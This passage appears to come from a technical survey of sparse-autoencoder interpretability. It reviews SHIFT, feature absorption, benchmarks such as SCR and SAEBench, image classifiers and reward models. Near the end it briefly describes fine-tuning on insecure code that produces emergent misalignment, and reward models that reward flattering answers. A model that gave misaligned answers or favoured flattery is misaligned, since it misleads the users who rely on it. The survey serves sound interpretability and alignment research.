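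*Decoding Dark Matter* cites an earlier Anthropic study of a much larger model. That study found features for some of San Francisco's neighborhoods but not for smaller places such as coffee shops. To find features that an existing dictionary misses, the researchers fine-tune it on text about the relevant subject. For physics, they started with 9,200 tokens from physics papers and retrieved 13.9 million related tokens from a general web corpus. The resulting dictionary had features for a larger share of rare physics words than one fine-tuned on the whole corpus.

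They also tried changing the training objective. Ordinary training minimizes the average loss, so a few badly reconstructed texts have little influence. The alternative gives more weight to large losses:

$$\tilde{L}_t = \frac{1}{t}\log\!\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} e^{\,tL_i}\right),$$

where $L_i$ is the loss on example $i$ and $t$ sets how much the large losses count. For two examples with losses of 1 and 3, this gives about 2.0 when $t$ is close to zero, 2.43 when $t = 1$ and 2.93 when $t = 10$. The researchers found that dictionaries trained this way covered more rare concepts, but they expect the features to give less precise control, and used ordinary training for their own SHIFT experiment. One could perhaps build the list with the first kind of dictionary and ablate with the second.

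### One concept spread over many features

In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) studied how dictionaries represent a word's first letter, which is known for every token. In one dictionary for Gemma-2-2B, they found one feature for words that start with a lowercase "l" and another for words that start with a capital "L". To detect such splits, they trained a probe on the single best feature, then on the best two, and so on. If adding a feature makes the probe much more accurate, the concept is probably split across features.

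Both of these features are easy to recognize, so the split does no harm by itself. It becomes a problem for SHIFT when the resulting features fall below the cut-off. The 0.4 remainder in the invented example could consist of eight features that each contribute 0.05, and a cut-off of 0.1 would leave all of them off the list. An investigator could guard against this by grouping features with similar directions and applying the cut-off to each group's total.

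A dictionary that is too small can have the reverse problem, with one feature covering several concepts. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg describe a feature in a 4,096-feature dictionary that responds both to mathematical transformations and to questions about the robots in the Transformers franchise. A dictionary 32 times as wide had separate features for the two. With the smaller dictionary, a judge would have to keep or reject both concepts together.

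Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, argue against looking for a single correct dictionary size. Some features of a large dictionary contain information that a smaller one lacks, while others break down into simpler parts. For example, they found that a feature for Einstein breaks down into "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". Similarly, a feature labeled "nurse" could combine health care with being a woman, and its label would not reveal the second part.

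### Features that absorb other features

Absorption is harder to notice than splitting, because the general feature still looks right. It arises when one concept implies another, as the word "short" implies "starts with S". Suppose the two concepts have directions at right angles, and both are present with strength 1. Separate features for them incur an L1 penalty of 2. A single feature halfway between them reconstructs the same vector with an activation of $\sqrt{2}$, or about 1.41, so the penalty is lower. TopK training similarly favors the merged feature, because it uses one of the $K$ places instead of two.

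Chanin and colleagues confirmed this with four artificial features in a 50-dimensional space. When the features occurred independently, the autoencoder recovered all four. They then changed the data so that feature 1 occurred only with feature 0. The autoencoder's version of feature 0 stopped responding whenever feature 1 was present, and the direction of its version of feature 1 became a mixture of the two features' directions. The other two features, which still occurred independently, were unaffected.

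The researchers found the same thing in Gemma-2-2B. One feature detected words that start with "S" fairly well, with an F1 score of 0.81, but did not respond to "short". A separate feature for the word "short" had absorbed the information that it starts with "S". This feature's direction had only about a fifth of the main feature's similarity to the "starts with S" direction, but the feature was about five times as active, so it contributed about as much. Ablating it had by far the largest effect on the model's ability to name the first letter of "short". When the researchers first removed the "starts with S" component from the feature, ablating the rest had no significant effect. They found absorption in every dictionary they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and changing the width or sparsity did not eliminate it.

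For SHIFT, the worst case would be a feature that looks relevant to the task but has absorbed part of the spurious signal. For example, a feature for "midwife" could absorb part of the direction for women, because nearly all midwives in the training text are women. A judge would keep the feature as evidence of profession, so some of the gender signal would remain.

An investigator can look for this without any labels by checking how much of a rejected direction each kept feature adds to the activations. If $\mathbf{g}$ is the direction of the rejected "she" feature, that amount is

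$$\bar{f}_i\,(\mathbf{v}_i\cdot\mathbf{g}).$$

The cosine similarity alone would be misleading, since the "short" feature had a small similarity but a high activation that made up for it. Very small similarities mean little, because two random directions in Pythia's 512 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.04.

Checking only whether two features are always active together is an unreliable way to tell whether one is the parent of the other, as Cao, Nhat and colleagues (2026) show in *Tree SAE*. By that test, a feature for words such as "today" and "morning" was the parent of one for words such as "Republican" and "Democrat", because it was weakly active on the same tokens. Cao and colleagues also require both features to point toward the more specific concept. They build both conditions into a new kind of autoencoder, which avoids absorption about as well as earlier designs or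 better.

Some evidence suggests that absorption fades as dictionaries grow. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features on two text-embedding models. A feature for words that start with "a" became less accurate as the dictionary grew, then recovered at the largest sizes. The dip disappeared when the smaller dictionaries were allowed as many active features as the largest ones, so an overly tight sparsity limit may have caused it. Chanin and colleagues tested Gemma dictionaries of about 16,000 and 65,000 features, which are smaller than the largest embedding dictionaries, and they tested individual tokens instead of whole texts, so the two results may be compatible. An investigator who uses existing dictionaries still has to expect absorption.

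### Another training run, another dictionary

A dictionary may miss a concept by chance, because training starts from random weights and the result depends on them. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained dictionaries of 131,072 features on the language model Llama 3 8B. Dictionaries that differed only in their random starting weights shared just 30% of their features.

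Peng, Kleinberg and Garg reach a more optimistic conclusion from the embedding models. They counted two features as a match if their directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. About 70% of the features in a dictionary of 4,096 had a match in every larger dictionary. Dictionaries trained on different collections of text shared between 26% and 59% of their features, compared with at most 15% for principal component analysis, a standard method for finding directions. More common features were more likely to persist.

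Part of the disagreement may come from dictionary size. The 4,096 features in the small dictionary are presumably the most common ones, while a dictionary of 131,072 also includes many rare ones that could easily differ between runs. If so, a feature for "she" should appear in nearly every dictionary, but an investigator has less reason to expect that a feature for an unusual spurious signal will.

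Even if separate runs found the same features, that would not prove the features are the right ones. Plascencia (2026), in *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, tested whether sparse autoencoders recover the right features, using artificial data whose true features were known. Each data point combined at most about eight of 256 planted features in a 64-dimensional space. None of 200 training runs recovered all the planted features, although the reconstructions were nearly perfect. In most settings, a typical planted feature's closest match among the learned features had a cosine similarity between 0.5 and 0.7. Training for twice as long did not help, and neither did a more common training method in 3,300 further runs.

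These autoencoders were of the simplest L1 type, without the techniques that developers have since added. An investigator who checked sparsity would also reject such a dictionary, because between 23% and 48% of the learned features were active on an average example, roughly 10 to 28 times the true share. But Plascencia's result shows that a dictionary can have a small reconstruction error without having found the underlying concepts.

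### Using several dictionaries together

If each run finds different features, combining runs should find more of them. In *Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders*, Gadgil, Lin and Lee (2026) tried two ways of combining eight dictionaries. In bagging, the eight differ only in their starting weights, and the ensemble averages their reconstructions. In boosting, each new dictionary trains on what the previous ones failed to reconstruct, so the second dictionary's features make part of the first one's SAE error readable.

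On Gemma-2-2B, boosting explained 99.5% of the variance, compared with 94.8% for a single dictionary with the same total number of features. Its features were also more stable across runs. When Gadgil and colleagues matched each feature with the most similar one from another run, the average similarity was 0.58 for boosting and 0.27 for the single dictionary.

They then ran an automated version of SHIFT on Pythia-70M. It used gender labels to choose 20 features to ablate and measured how much of the accuracy gap between the original probe and the oracle this closed:

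$$S = \frac{A_{\text{ablated}} - A_{\text{original}}}{A_{\text{oracle}} - A_{\text{original}}} .$$

For professors and nurses, boosting scored 0.066, the single large dictionary 0.047 and bagging 0.021. All three scores are very low. Boosting's advantage over the single dictionary is about 2% of the gap, and their uncertainty ranges overlap. By the same formula, the original SHIFT experiment scores 0.86 before retraining. The scores are not directly comparable, because that experiment ablated 55 features from many parts of the model, while Gadgil and colleagues ablated 20 from a single layer.

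Gadgil and colleagues suggest that bagging did badly because it produces more than 20 similar features for gender. Averaging makes this worse, because if each of the eight dictionaries has its own "she" feature, each one contributes only an eighth of its usual amount, and ablating one leaves the other seven in place. Extra dictionaries are probably more useful for finding concepts than for removing them. An investigator could build a separate list from each dictionary, read any features that have no close match on the first list, and ablate with one dictionary at a time.

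### Cutting the dictionary to an eighth of its width

*Decoding Dark Matter* contains the most direct test of what happens when SHIFT's dictionary lacks the features it needs. The researchers kept only the first 4,096 of the 32,768 features in each Pythia dictionary and reran the biography experiment. They then fine-tuned the cut dictionaries on eight million tokens of related text and ran the experiment again. They found this text by searching The Pile for passages similar to five biographies from the dataset. The last column follows from the profession and gender accuracies because the four groups are equal in size.

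| Dictionary (%) | Profession | Gender | Worst group | Female professors and male nurses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full width | 88.5 | 54.0 | 76.0 | 84.5 |
| Cut | 80.5 | 68.2 | 48.6 | 62.3 |
| Cut, then fine-tuned | 89.6 | 52.2 | 78.8 | 87.4 |
| Full width, probe retrained | 93.1 | 52.0 | 89.0 | 91.1 |
| Cut, probe retrained | 80.0 | 68.8 | 57.1 | 61.2 |
| Cut, then fine-tuned, probe retrained | 93.2 | 52.1 | 88.5 | 91.1 |

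With the cut dictionary, the probe still relied substantially on gender, and retraining did not help. Fine-tuning the same 4,096 features on suitable text restored nearly everything. So the dictionary's width mattered less than whether its features covered the relevant concepts.

The full-width results are not quite comparable with those for the cut dictionary. The paper describes choosing features with the feature skyline method, which uses labels from the balanced set, and trying between 1 and 200 features. But its full-width results are identical to those that Marks and colleagues obtained with human judgment and 55 features, so they may have been copied from the earlier paper. The closest match for the cut dictionary is Marks and colleagues' own feature skyline at full width, which scored 88.5% for profession, 54.3% for gender and 62.9% in the worst group.

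Against that baseline, cutting the dictionary still lowers profession accuracy by 8 points and raises gender accuracy by about 14. Only the fall in the worst group looks smaller, at 14 points instead of 27, and the skyline's worst-group figure is unreliable because it doesn't fit its other two scores. No one has published a full-width skyline with retraining, so the drop from 93.1% to 80.0% has no exact counterpart. Poor selection is unlikely to explain that drop, since the cut dictionary had balanced labels and a choice of how many features to ablate. The comparison between the cut dictionary and its fine-tuned version is the strongest part of the experiment because it uses the same method for both.

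A dictionary trained with only 4,096 features would presumably have used them for the most common concepts, including gendered words. Keeping the first 4,096 features of a larger dictionary instead preserved an arbitrary eighth of it, so if the features were in no particular order, only about seven of the 55 that the human judge rejected would have survived. The researchers present this cut as a worst case. It shows how SHIFT fails when features are missing, but not how often an ordinary dictionary would lack them.

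The experiment also included fine-tuning at full width. This made more features active on the biographies (908, up from 602), and those features accounted for part of what had been SAE error. The paper's headline result is that worst-group accuracy before retraining rose from 76.0% to 88.5%, but the 88.5% can't be right if the groups were equal in size. The same row lists accuracies of 90.2% for profession and 53.4% for gender, so female professors and male nurses average 86.8%, and the worst group can't score higher than that. There was probably a real improvement, since profession accuracy also rose by 1.7 points. After retraining, fine-tuning added at most half a point on any measure.

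Fine-tuning can repair a dictionary that lacks the right features, and it needs a handful of examples and some unlabeled text. It isn't clear whether the five biographies came from the ambiguous set, but retrieving similar text from a general corpus would probably bring in female professors and male nurses either way.

### Measuring the contribution of the SAE error

Marks and colleagues treat the SAE error as one more component of the model and estimate its effect as they would a feature's. They noticed that the error accounted for a smaller share of the total effect in dictionaries that seemed better, and they suggest using this share to measure dictionary quality. For a linear probe on the same layer as the dictionary, an investigator can calculate exactly what share of the gap between the classes comes from the error.

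This check measures how much of the gap is unexplained, but it can't identify the cause. On the ambiguous set, an error that separates female nurses from male professors could contain gender, profession or both. If the error accounts for a large share of the gap, that is a reason to fine-tune the dictionary or add a boosted one. A small share suggests that the error contains little of the signal, but it doesn't rule out absorption, because an absorbed signal is inside a feature.

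The investigator can also remove the error entirely and see what changes. In their grammar experiments, Marks and colleagues found that removing the error from the running total severely disrupted the model, while removing it from the attention and feed-forward blocks did less damage. With dictionaries at many layers, a fall in accuracy may therefore come from general damage rather than the loss of a particular concept. A single dictionary at the probe's layer avoids this problem because no later layers have to process the altered activations.

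However, the probe could still classify nearly every biography correctly without the error, even if the error carried a strong gender signal, because either gender or profession is enough to classify the ambiguous set. Comparing each biography's score with and without the error would be more sensitive than measuring accuracy.

If the error remains a concern, the investigator could train the new probe on the reconstruction alone, so that nothing in the error can affect it. The probe would also lose any information about profession that the error contains, and probes trained on dictionary features have often done worse than ordinary ones. The loss might be acceptable where an undetected spurious signal would be harmful.

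### Planting a concept and looking for it

The checks so far can reveal that something is missing, but they do not measure how often the whole procedure misses a signal. Researchers could estimate that by planting a signal and seeing whether judges who don't know what to look for can find it. For example, they could rewrite the ambiguous biographies so that all the nurses' biographies use British spelling and all the professors' use American spelling, confirm that the probe relies on spelling, and then give its feature list to the judges.

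If the judges find all 20 planted signals, the true miss rate could still be as high as 13.9%, at 95% confidence. With 200 signals, the limit falls to 1.5%. Plascencia uses the same calculation for runs with no recoveries. These limits apply only to signals like the planted ones, and researchers will plant signals they can think of.

*Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (Klotz, Dantas and colleagues, 2026) introduces a related test for image models. The test uses images in which people have marked attributes, such as a bird's striped belly, and searches for a group of features that together match each attribute. It first picks the feature that fits best. It then repeatedly sets aside the images already covered and picks the feature that best fits the rest, stopping when another feature no longer improves the match. An attribute therefore counts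 as found even if it is split across several features.

A feature could still match an attribute by coincidence, or because it responds to something that usually accompanies the attribute. Klotz and colleagues therefore made pairs of images that differ in a single attribute and checked whether the matched features turned on or off as expected. They also subtracted the matching score of an untrained autoencoder, because a larger dictionary is more likely to produce matches by chance. Larger dictionaries matched the annotations better, but their features tended to respond less reliably to the controlled changes, and Klotz and colleagues recommend moderate sizes.

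An investigator could change only the pronouns in a biography and note which features change. Any kept feature that does may have absorbed gender information. This works well for signals someone has already thought to test, but it cannot reveal others.

Comparing several dictionaries gives a rough estimate of how many concepts remain unnamed. Suppose judges find 12 concepts with one dictionary and 10 with another, including 8 found with both. They have found 14 in all. If the two dictionaries missed concepts independently, the estimated total would be $12 \times 10 / 8 = 15$, so about one would still be missing. Independence is doubtful because both dictionaries tend to capture common concepts and do poorly on the same passages, so the true total is probably higher.

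### What no check can rule out

These checks can all miss a signal if it is unlike anything the researchers planted and every dictionary misses it, or if it is absent from the biographies used to build the list. Attribution measures a feature's effect on particular inputs, so a feature that is never active on them scores zero. A list built before deployment will not include a phrase that first appears afterward, even if the probe reacts strongly to it.

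Some concepts don't fit the form of a feature. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, treat a concept as a set of activation vectors. They prove that a finite group of ReLU features can pick out exactly that set, by all being active at once, only if no other example lies in, or arbitrarily close to, the region spanned by the concept's examples. Suppose a model represents opinions along a line from very negative to very positive. "Strong opinion" covers both ends, and neutral texts lie between them. If all the features in a group are active at both ends, they are all active in the middle too, so the group can't separate strong opinions from neutral ones.

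An investigator could handle this case by counting the concept as present when either of two features is active, as Klotz and colleagues' matching method allows. The theorem matters less for a linear probe, which can't single out both ends of a line either. It is a more serious limit when the classifier is a deep network. Zhang and colleagues also cite an argument that machines have concepts that people have no words for. A feature for such a concept could be on the list and have a large effect, and a judge would still find it unreadable.

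An incomplete dictionary can still reveal some of what a classifier relies on, as it did with gender in the biography probe. But it could not rule out that the repaired probe relied on something else it shouldn't.

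## Larger models, automated judging and harder tasks

Pythia-70M is tiny by current standards, and English marks gender with a handful of common words. Dictionaries for a larger model take more compute to train and give a person more features to read. Larger models also do harder tasks, where a spurious signal may not be tied to particular words. Researchers have tried replacing the human judge with automatic scores, and have applied parts of the procedure to image classifiers, language models during fine-tuning, and reward models.

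### What grows with the model

A sparse autoencoder has one encoder weight and one decoder weight for each pair of a feature and an activation dimension, so with $m$ features and $d$ dimensions it has about $2dm$ weights. Each Pythia-70M dictionary has 32,768 features and 512 dimensions, which gives about 34 million weights. The 16 dictionaries that come before the probe have about 537 million weights in total, nearly eight times as many as Pythia-70M itself.

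If the number of features stays at 64 per dimension, the size of a dictionary grows with the square of $d$. Gemma-2-2B's activations have 2,304 dimensions, so a dictionary at this ratio would have about 680 million weights. The computation needed to train on a given amount of text grows in proportion to the number of features, so a dictionary of 65,536 features needs about 16 times as much as one of 4,096. Public collections such as Gemma Scope spare most users this training, but only for the models they cover.

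A better type of dictionary can save work by reducing the number of dictionaries needed. On the Pythia task, profession accuracy rose only to 79% with standard L1 dictionaries for the running total in the last two layers before the probe, but reached 90% with the single TopK dictionary that Karvonen and colleagues used.

A larger model also helps because a dictionary can only isolate concepts the model represents. Probes on Pythia-70M were poor at identifying the product category of an Amazon review, so Karvonen and colleagues could use the reviews only with Gemma.

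### Turning SHIFT into a score

Karvonen and colleagues introduced spurious correlation removal (SCR) to compare dictionaries without having a person read features each time. SCR is the fraction of the accuracy gap between the biased probe and the oracle that an ablation closes. For SHIFT on Pythia-70M, it is $(88.5 - 61.9)/(93.0 - 61.9) = 0.86$, and the original experiment's other results can be converted in the same way. Gadgil and colleagues later used SCR to score their ensembles.

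| Method, converted to an SCR score | Pythia-70M | Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|
| SHIFT | 0.86 | 0.30 |
| SHIFT with retraining | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Feature skyline | 0.86 | 0.48 |
| Neuron skyline | 0.44 | −0.10 |

In the Gemma column, SHIFT gets only 0.30 before retraining, probably because of the misplaced threshold discussed earlier. The SCR test never retrains the probe, so the same problem could lower its scores, and a low score is weak evidence that a dictionary failed to separate the two signals.

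In the full version of the test, a language model judges the features that matter most to the biased probe. As reported earlier, its judgments agree moderately with those of humans. The quick version instead trains a second probe to predict the spurious signal and ablates the features that matter most to that probe, which is the same kind of selection the feature skyline uses. The second probe needs gender labels from outside the ambiguous set.

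Anyone with those labels already knows the spurious signal, so the quick version tests whether a dictionary separates two known concepts, not whether a reader could have discovered one of them. A dictionary with unreadable gender features could score as well as one with a clear feature for "she". Karvonen and colleagues regard the quick version as a good proxy because the two versions give similar scores and the language model judged that most of the features the quick version selects are interpretable. But recognizing gender in a feature selected for predicting gender is easier than noticing it on an unlabeled list. Later work such as *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (2026) uses the quick version.

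On Gemma, Karvonen and colleagues removed profession instead of gender, and the results were mixed. With the best dictionary for each pair, gender accuracy rose from 64% to 83% for professors and nurses, and from 69% to 94% for architects and journalists. Profession accuracy fell from 86% to 65% for the first pair and from 80% to 55% for the second. Profession is probably harder to remove than gender because so many words are evidence of it. For professors and nurses, the ablation left some of that evidence in place.

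### A test that needs no confound

SCR requires a dataset with two labels that researchers can make agree. Few datasets have them, so Karvonen and colleagues devised a second test, targeted probe perturbation (TPP), which works on any set of texts divided into several classes. They train one probe per class, such as "nurse" or "attorney", to tell that class from the rest. They then ablate the features that contribute most to one probe and measure how much accuracy each probe loses.

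Let $A_j$ be the accuracy of the probe for class $j$, and $A_{i,j}$ its accuracy after the ablation of the features for class $i$. The score is

$$S_{\text{TPP}} = \operatorname*{mean}_{i}\,(A_i - A_{i,i}) \;-\; \operatorname*{mean}_{i \neq j}\,(A_j - A_{i,j}) .$$

In an invented example, ablating each class's features lowers the accuracy of that class's probe by 25 percentage points and the accuracy of the other probes by 3, which gives a score of 0.22. A probe that starts at 95% and falls to chance loses 45 points, so the highest realistic score is a little under 0.5.

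TPP has no spurious signal, so what it measures is even further from SHIFT than what SCR measures. Without the language model judge, TPP also gave a relatively good score on Gemma to a randomly initialized autoencoder, whose features had learned nothing. About 9,000 of those features were active at once, several times the number of dimensions in the activation, and Karvonen and colleagues attribute the good score to this density. Presumably, ablating the features most closely aligned with a probe's direction removed much of what that probe used.

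Among trained dictionaries, the newer TopK and JumpReLU types scored higher than the standard L1 type on both tests. JumpReLU sets a feature's activation to zero unless it exceeds a threshold learned for that feature. On SCR, the best TopK and JumpReLU dictionaries had between 20 and 100 features active per token.

### SAEBench

*SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) combined the two tests with six others and applied them to more than 200 dictionaries of seven types. The dictionaries had between about 4,000 and 65,000 features and came from the middle layers of Gemma-2-2B and Pythia-160M. On a single consumer graphics card, SCR took six minutes per dictionary and TPP took two, after a reusable setup.

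Matryoshka autoencoders did best on SCR at the usual sparsity levels. In their nested dictionaries, a small group of features has to reconstruct the activation on its own, then a larger group that includes the first has to do the same, and so on. The small group can't rely on more specific features outside it to handle exceptions, so its general features are more likely to stay general. They reconstructed activations slightly worse than some other types, so someone who chose a dictionary for SHIFT by its reconstruction error could pick the wrong one.

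The benchmark's results on width are more worrying for larger models. For most dictionary types, the SCR score fell as the dictionary grew from 4,000 to 65,000 features, with the number of ablated features held fixed. Ablating more features did not remove the pattern. Only the Matryoshka type generally improved with width. The researchers suspect that wider dictionaries split a concept into more pieces or let specific features absorb parts of it. They trained all the dictionaries on the same 500 million tokens, so the widest ones may also have needed more text.

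The Matryoshka advantage did not appear on Pythia-160M. The researchers think smaller models represent professions and demographic groups too weakly for the test to work well, so they base their main conclusions on Gemma-2-2B. They also scored public dictionaries for Gemma-2-9B.

### An audit of the two tests

*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) reran these tests five times on each of four public dictionaries, including one for the eight-billion-parameter Llama-3.1-8B. The table gives the average scores by number of features ablated.

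| Model and approximate width | SCR, 10 features | SCR, 20 | SCR, 100 | SCR, 500 | TPP, 10 | TPP, 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small, 32,000 | 0.128 | 0.181 | 0.250 | 0.222 | 0.021 | 0.337 |
| Gemma-2-2B, 16,000 | 0.287 | 0.363 | 0.347 | 0.302 | 0.037 | 0.400 |
| Gemma-2-2B, 65,000 | 0.174 | 0.263 | 0.364 | 0.351 | 0.025 | 0.345 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, 32,000 | 0.121 | 0.163 | 0.227 | 0.241 | 0.017 | 0.127 |

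The scores are far below the 0.86 that SHIFT achieved on Pythia-70M. For Llama, ablating 500 features, more than most people would want to read, recovers less than a quarter of the lost accuracy. The comparison somewhat overstates the problem, since the test uses one dictionary, averages over several pairs of classes and does not retrain the probe. The two Gemma rows also show why a wider dictionary means more reading. The narrower dictionary scores much higher when 10 features are ablated, but the wider one catches up by 100.

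Chanin's main finding is that the scores measure dictionary quality poorly. A good measure should rise as a dictionary trains, or at least not fall. Chanin trained four dictionaries on Gemma-2-2B for 1.5 billion tokens and scored them during training. With 10 ablated features, two dictionaries' SCR scores fell by 0.065 and 0.033 per billion tokens, or about 0.10 and 0.05 over the run. With 500 features, both SCR and TPP fell. Karvonen and colleagues had found that scores improved with training, but they trained for only 200 million tokens, and most of the gain came in the first 20 million. The two results are compatible if the scores rise quickly and then slowly fall.

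A second check used artificial activations, for which the right dictionary is known. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) generates them from 16,384 planted features, some of which can be active only when a more general one is. Chanin trained 35 dictionaries of 4,096 features on this data and added a perfect one that contained the 4,096 most common planted features with their exact activations. With 10 features ablated, the perfect dictionary had a lower SCR score than 11 of the 35 trained ones.

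Chanin compared the SCR scores with how closely each dictionary's directions matched the planted ones. The rank correlation was 0.65 with 10 ablated features but −0.64 with 500, so with 500 the better dictionaries tended to score worse. One possible reason is that a perfect dictionary needs only one or two ablations to remove a simple signal, and the test then forces hundreds more, which can damage the intended signal. A person using SHIFT would ablate only the features that look spurious, so SHIFT itself does not share this fault. But even with 10 features, the test's correlation ranged from −0.10 to 0.90 across variants of the artificial data.

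SCR does detect a badly broken dictionary. Chanin shuffled the directions of a Gemma dictionary among its features, so that each feature was active on the same inputs as before but had the wrong direction. SCR fell from 0.208 to −0.002. The automatic score for how well a language model can describe the features stayed at 0.790, because it depends only on when a feature is active. A list from the shuffled dictionary would have been just as convincing to a reader, but ablating the features would have done nothing useful.

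Chanin recommends that researchers stop using both tests. Small differences in these scores are indeed almost useless for choosing a dictionary for SHIFT. With 10 features ablated, SCR scores from two single runs must differ by at least 0.031 before the gap is larger than chance would explain. When Chanin compared four similar Matryoshka designs, a different one scored best in each of three training runs. *Aligned Training* (Brzozowski and Chung, 2026) uses SCR to support a new training method that ties each feature's encoder weights to its direction. The method beat standard training on Pythia-160M at every sparsity level, but on Gemma-2-2B it did slightly worse when few features were active and better when more were. Chanin's audit is a reason to wait for other evidence before relying on such differences.

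The gap between L1 dictionaries and newer types is more credible because it is larger and also appears in the raw accuracies on the original Pythia task.

### Image classifiers

Deleting a few tokens can remove a word like "she" from a text, but not the sea or forest background from a Waterbirds image. Three methods have found concepts in image models and then suppressed the ones related to the background, but only one uses a sparse autoencoder.

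The concept bottleneck in the biography experiment began with 20 keywords that a person had chosen. In *Discover-then-Name*, Rao, Mahajan and colleagues (2024) instead discover the concepts first and name them afterwards. They train a sparse autoencoder on CLIP's image activations, using a general collection of images. CLIP places images and words in the same space, so the researchers can name each feature after the closest of 20,000 common English words. They then train a linear classifier on the features.

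In their version of Waterbirds, every land bird in the training set appears on land and every water bird on water, so the bird and the background predict the label equally well. The classifier could use only five concepts per class. When the researchers kept only the concepts related to birds, accuracy rose from 71.3% to 86.6% on land birds over water, and from 57.5% to 71.3% on water birds over land. Accuracy on each of the two training groups fell by less than two points. Removing the bird concepts instead lowered accuracy on both unseen groups to under 29%, while accuracy on the training groups stayed at 95.0% and 85.8%. The remaining concepts must therefore have represented mostly the background.

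This is the closest image counterpart to SHIFT, and it supports the idea that readable features can separate signals that the labels do not. However, Rao and colleagues edited a classifier they had built from the features, as CircuitLasso does, so the result doesn't show that the method can diagnose an existing classifier. The automatic names can also mislead. When the researchers removed "bridge" from the vocabulary, features for two kinds of bridge received names such as "Prague" and "Lisbon". A judge who saw only those names could easily have thought the features represented places rather than bridges.

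In *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail*, Vitry, Edgeworth and colleagues (2026) work with an existing classifier. They extract ten concepts per class from small image patches using non-negative matrix factorization, which approximates activations as sums of a few parts with no negative values. For each of the classifier's mistakes, they then shift the activation a step in the direction that would correct the prediction and record which concepts turn on or off.

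Suppose the classifier uses the sea to recognize water birds. Correcting a missed water bird should turn the sea concept on, and correcting a land bird that it took for a water bird should turn the concept off. A concept for the bird's shape should change less, because a missed water bird already has the right shape. The score for a concept is

$$S = \tfrac{1}{2}\,(E_{\text{missed}} + E_{\text{mistaken}}),$$

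where $E_{\text{missed}}$ is the net share of missed birds for which the step turns the concept on, and $E_{\text{mistaken}}$ is the net share of mistaken ones for which it turns the concept off. If the shares for the sea were 70% and 60%, its score would be 0.65. Vitry and colleagues suppress every concept that scores above 0.55.

Worst-group accuracy rose by 17.9 points on Waterbirds and by 10.4 on CelebA, where the task is to recognize blond hair and the spurious signal is gender. Suppressing the same number of random concepts did not help on Waterbirds. The CelebA result is less certain, because random suppression gave widely varying results there and the test set contains only 180 blond men. If they are the worst group, the gain amounts to about 19 more people classified correctly. The concepts the method found on CelebA correlated only weakly with gender and seemed to represent hair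 shape and length.

The method needs no labels for the spurious signal, but it needs correctly labeled images that the classifier gets wrong. These are usually images on which the two signals disagree. A classifier trained on a perfectly ambiguous set makes almost no mistakes on similar data, so the method would have few such images to use. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) compared methods for correcting image classifiers and found a related problem. Many of the methods need group labels, but automatic labeling worked poorly when the rare groups were very small, and there were too few rare examples to choose settings reliably.

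*From Weights to Concepts*, described earlier, uses a language model to judge singular vectors of CLIP's weights and needs no dictionary or images. It edits CLIP itself, which classifies the birds by matching images to descriptions, without training on Waterbirds. Removing the background directions gave slightly higher worst-group accuracy than removing whole attention heads, which gave 68.0%. Removing random directions gave 45.1%, slightly lower than the unedited model.

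| Method on Waterbirds | Source of concepts | What selects the spurious ones | Worst group before (%) | Worst group after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rao and colleagues | Sparse autoencoder | A person, from the names | 57.5 | 71.3 |
| Vitry and colleagues | Matrix factorization | Gradients on mistakes | 45.9 | 63.8 |
| *From Weights to Concepts* | Singular vectors of the weights | A language model | 47.9 | 70.6 |

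The three rows come from different models and training conditions, so they can't be used to rank the methods. They show that a sparse autoencoder is one of several ways to get concepts that a judge can read. Its advantage on this task is that it worked with perfectly ambiguous training data in Rao and colleagues' experiment.

### Blocking a concept during fine-tuning

SHIFT removes a signal from a classifier that has already learned to use it. Casademunt, Juang and colleagues (2025), in *Steering Out-of-Distribution Generalization with Concept Ablation Fine-Tuning*, try to prevent a language model from learning to use the signal in the first place. They find directions in the model's activations, either with a sparse autoencoder or with principal component analysis, and a judge picks out the unwanted ones. During fine-tuning, they remove everything along those directions. If the columns of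 $V$ are perpendicular unit vectors that span the unwanted directions, the activation becomes

$$\mathbf{x}' = \mathbf{x} - VV^{\top}\mathbf{x} .$$

After training, the model runs without the ablation. It still represents the concept, but the new weights could not learn to use it during training. The projection removes more than setting features to zero does, because it also removes the parts of other features and of the SAE error that point in the same direction. It can therefore do more damage if the intended signal overlaps with the unwanted one.

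They tested the method on two multiple-choice tasks, in which a spurious cue accompanied the right answer during training, and on the insecure-code task described earlier, which causes emergent misalignment. On the insecure-code task, the method reduced misaligned answers by a factor of ten without harming performance on the training task.

A later comparison by Gilligan-Lee and colleagues, who were testing a competing method, was less favorable. Ablating autoencoder features during fine-tuning prevented less than half of the misaligned answers and lowered the score on the coding task. A different choice of directions could account for much of the gap between the two results, but together they suggest that success depends heavily on which directions the judge selects. The misalignment task is much closer to a realistic concern than the biographies are, since the model has 32 billion parameters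 and no short word list defines malicious intent.

### Reward models

SHIFT is well suited to reward models because a reward model is effectively a classifier. It learns from pairs of answers which one people preferred, and people sometimes prefer an answer because it flatters them. An investigator would want to read the features behind the model's scores, remove those for flattery and keep those for correctness. Several groups have worked on parts of this problem.

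*SteerRM* comes closest to the removal step. It generates pairs of responses that differ in format or style, uses them to find the autoencoder features that respond to the difference, and suppresses those features whenever the reward model runs, without retraining it. However, someone has to suspect a formatting bias before generating the pairs, so the method doesn't discover unknown biases.

*SAFER* (2025) is closer to the reading step. It trains a sparse autoencoder on a reward model's activations, compares chosen and rejected responses from a safety dataset, and keeps only the features rated most relevant to safety. It then tests these features by using them to corrupt or clean the preference data. This gives a readable account of part of what the reward model uses, but the search is limited to safety, a concept the researchers intended the model to learn, so it would miss an unexpected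 feature such as one for flattery.

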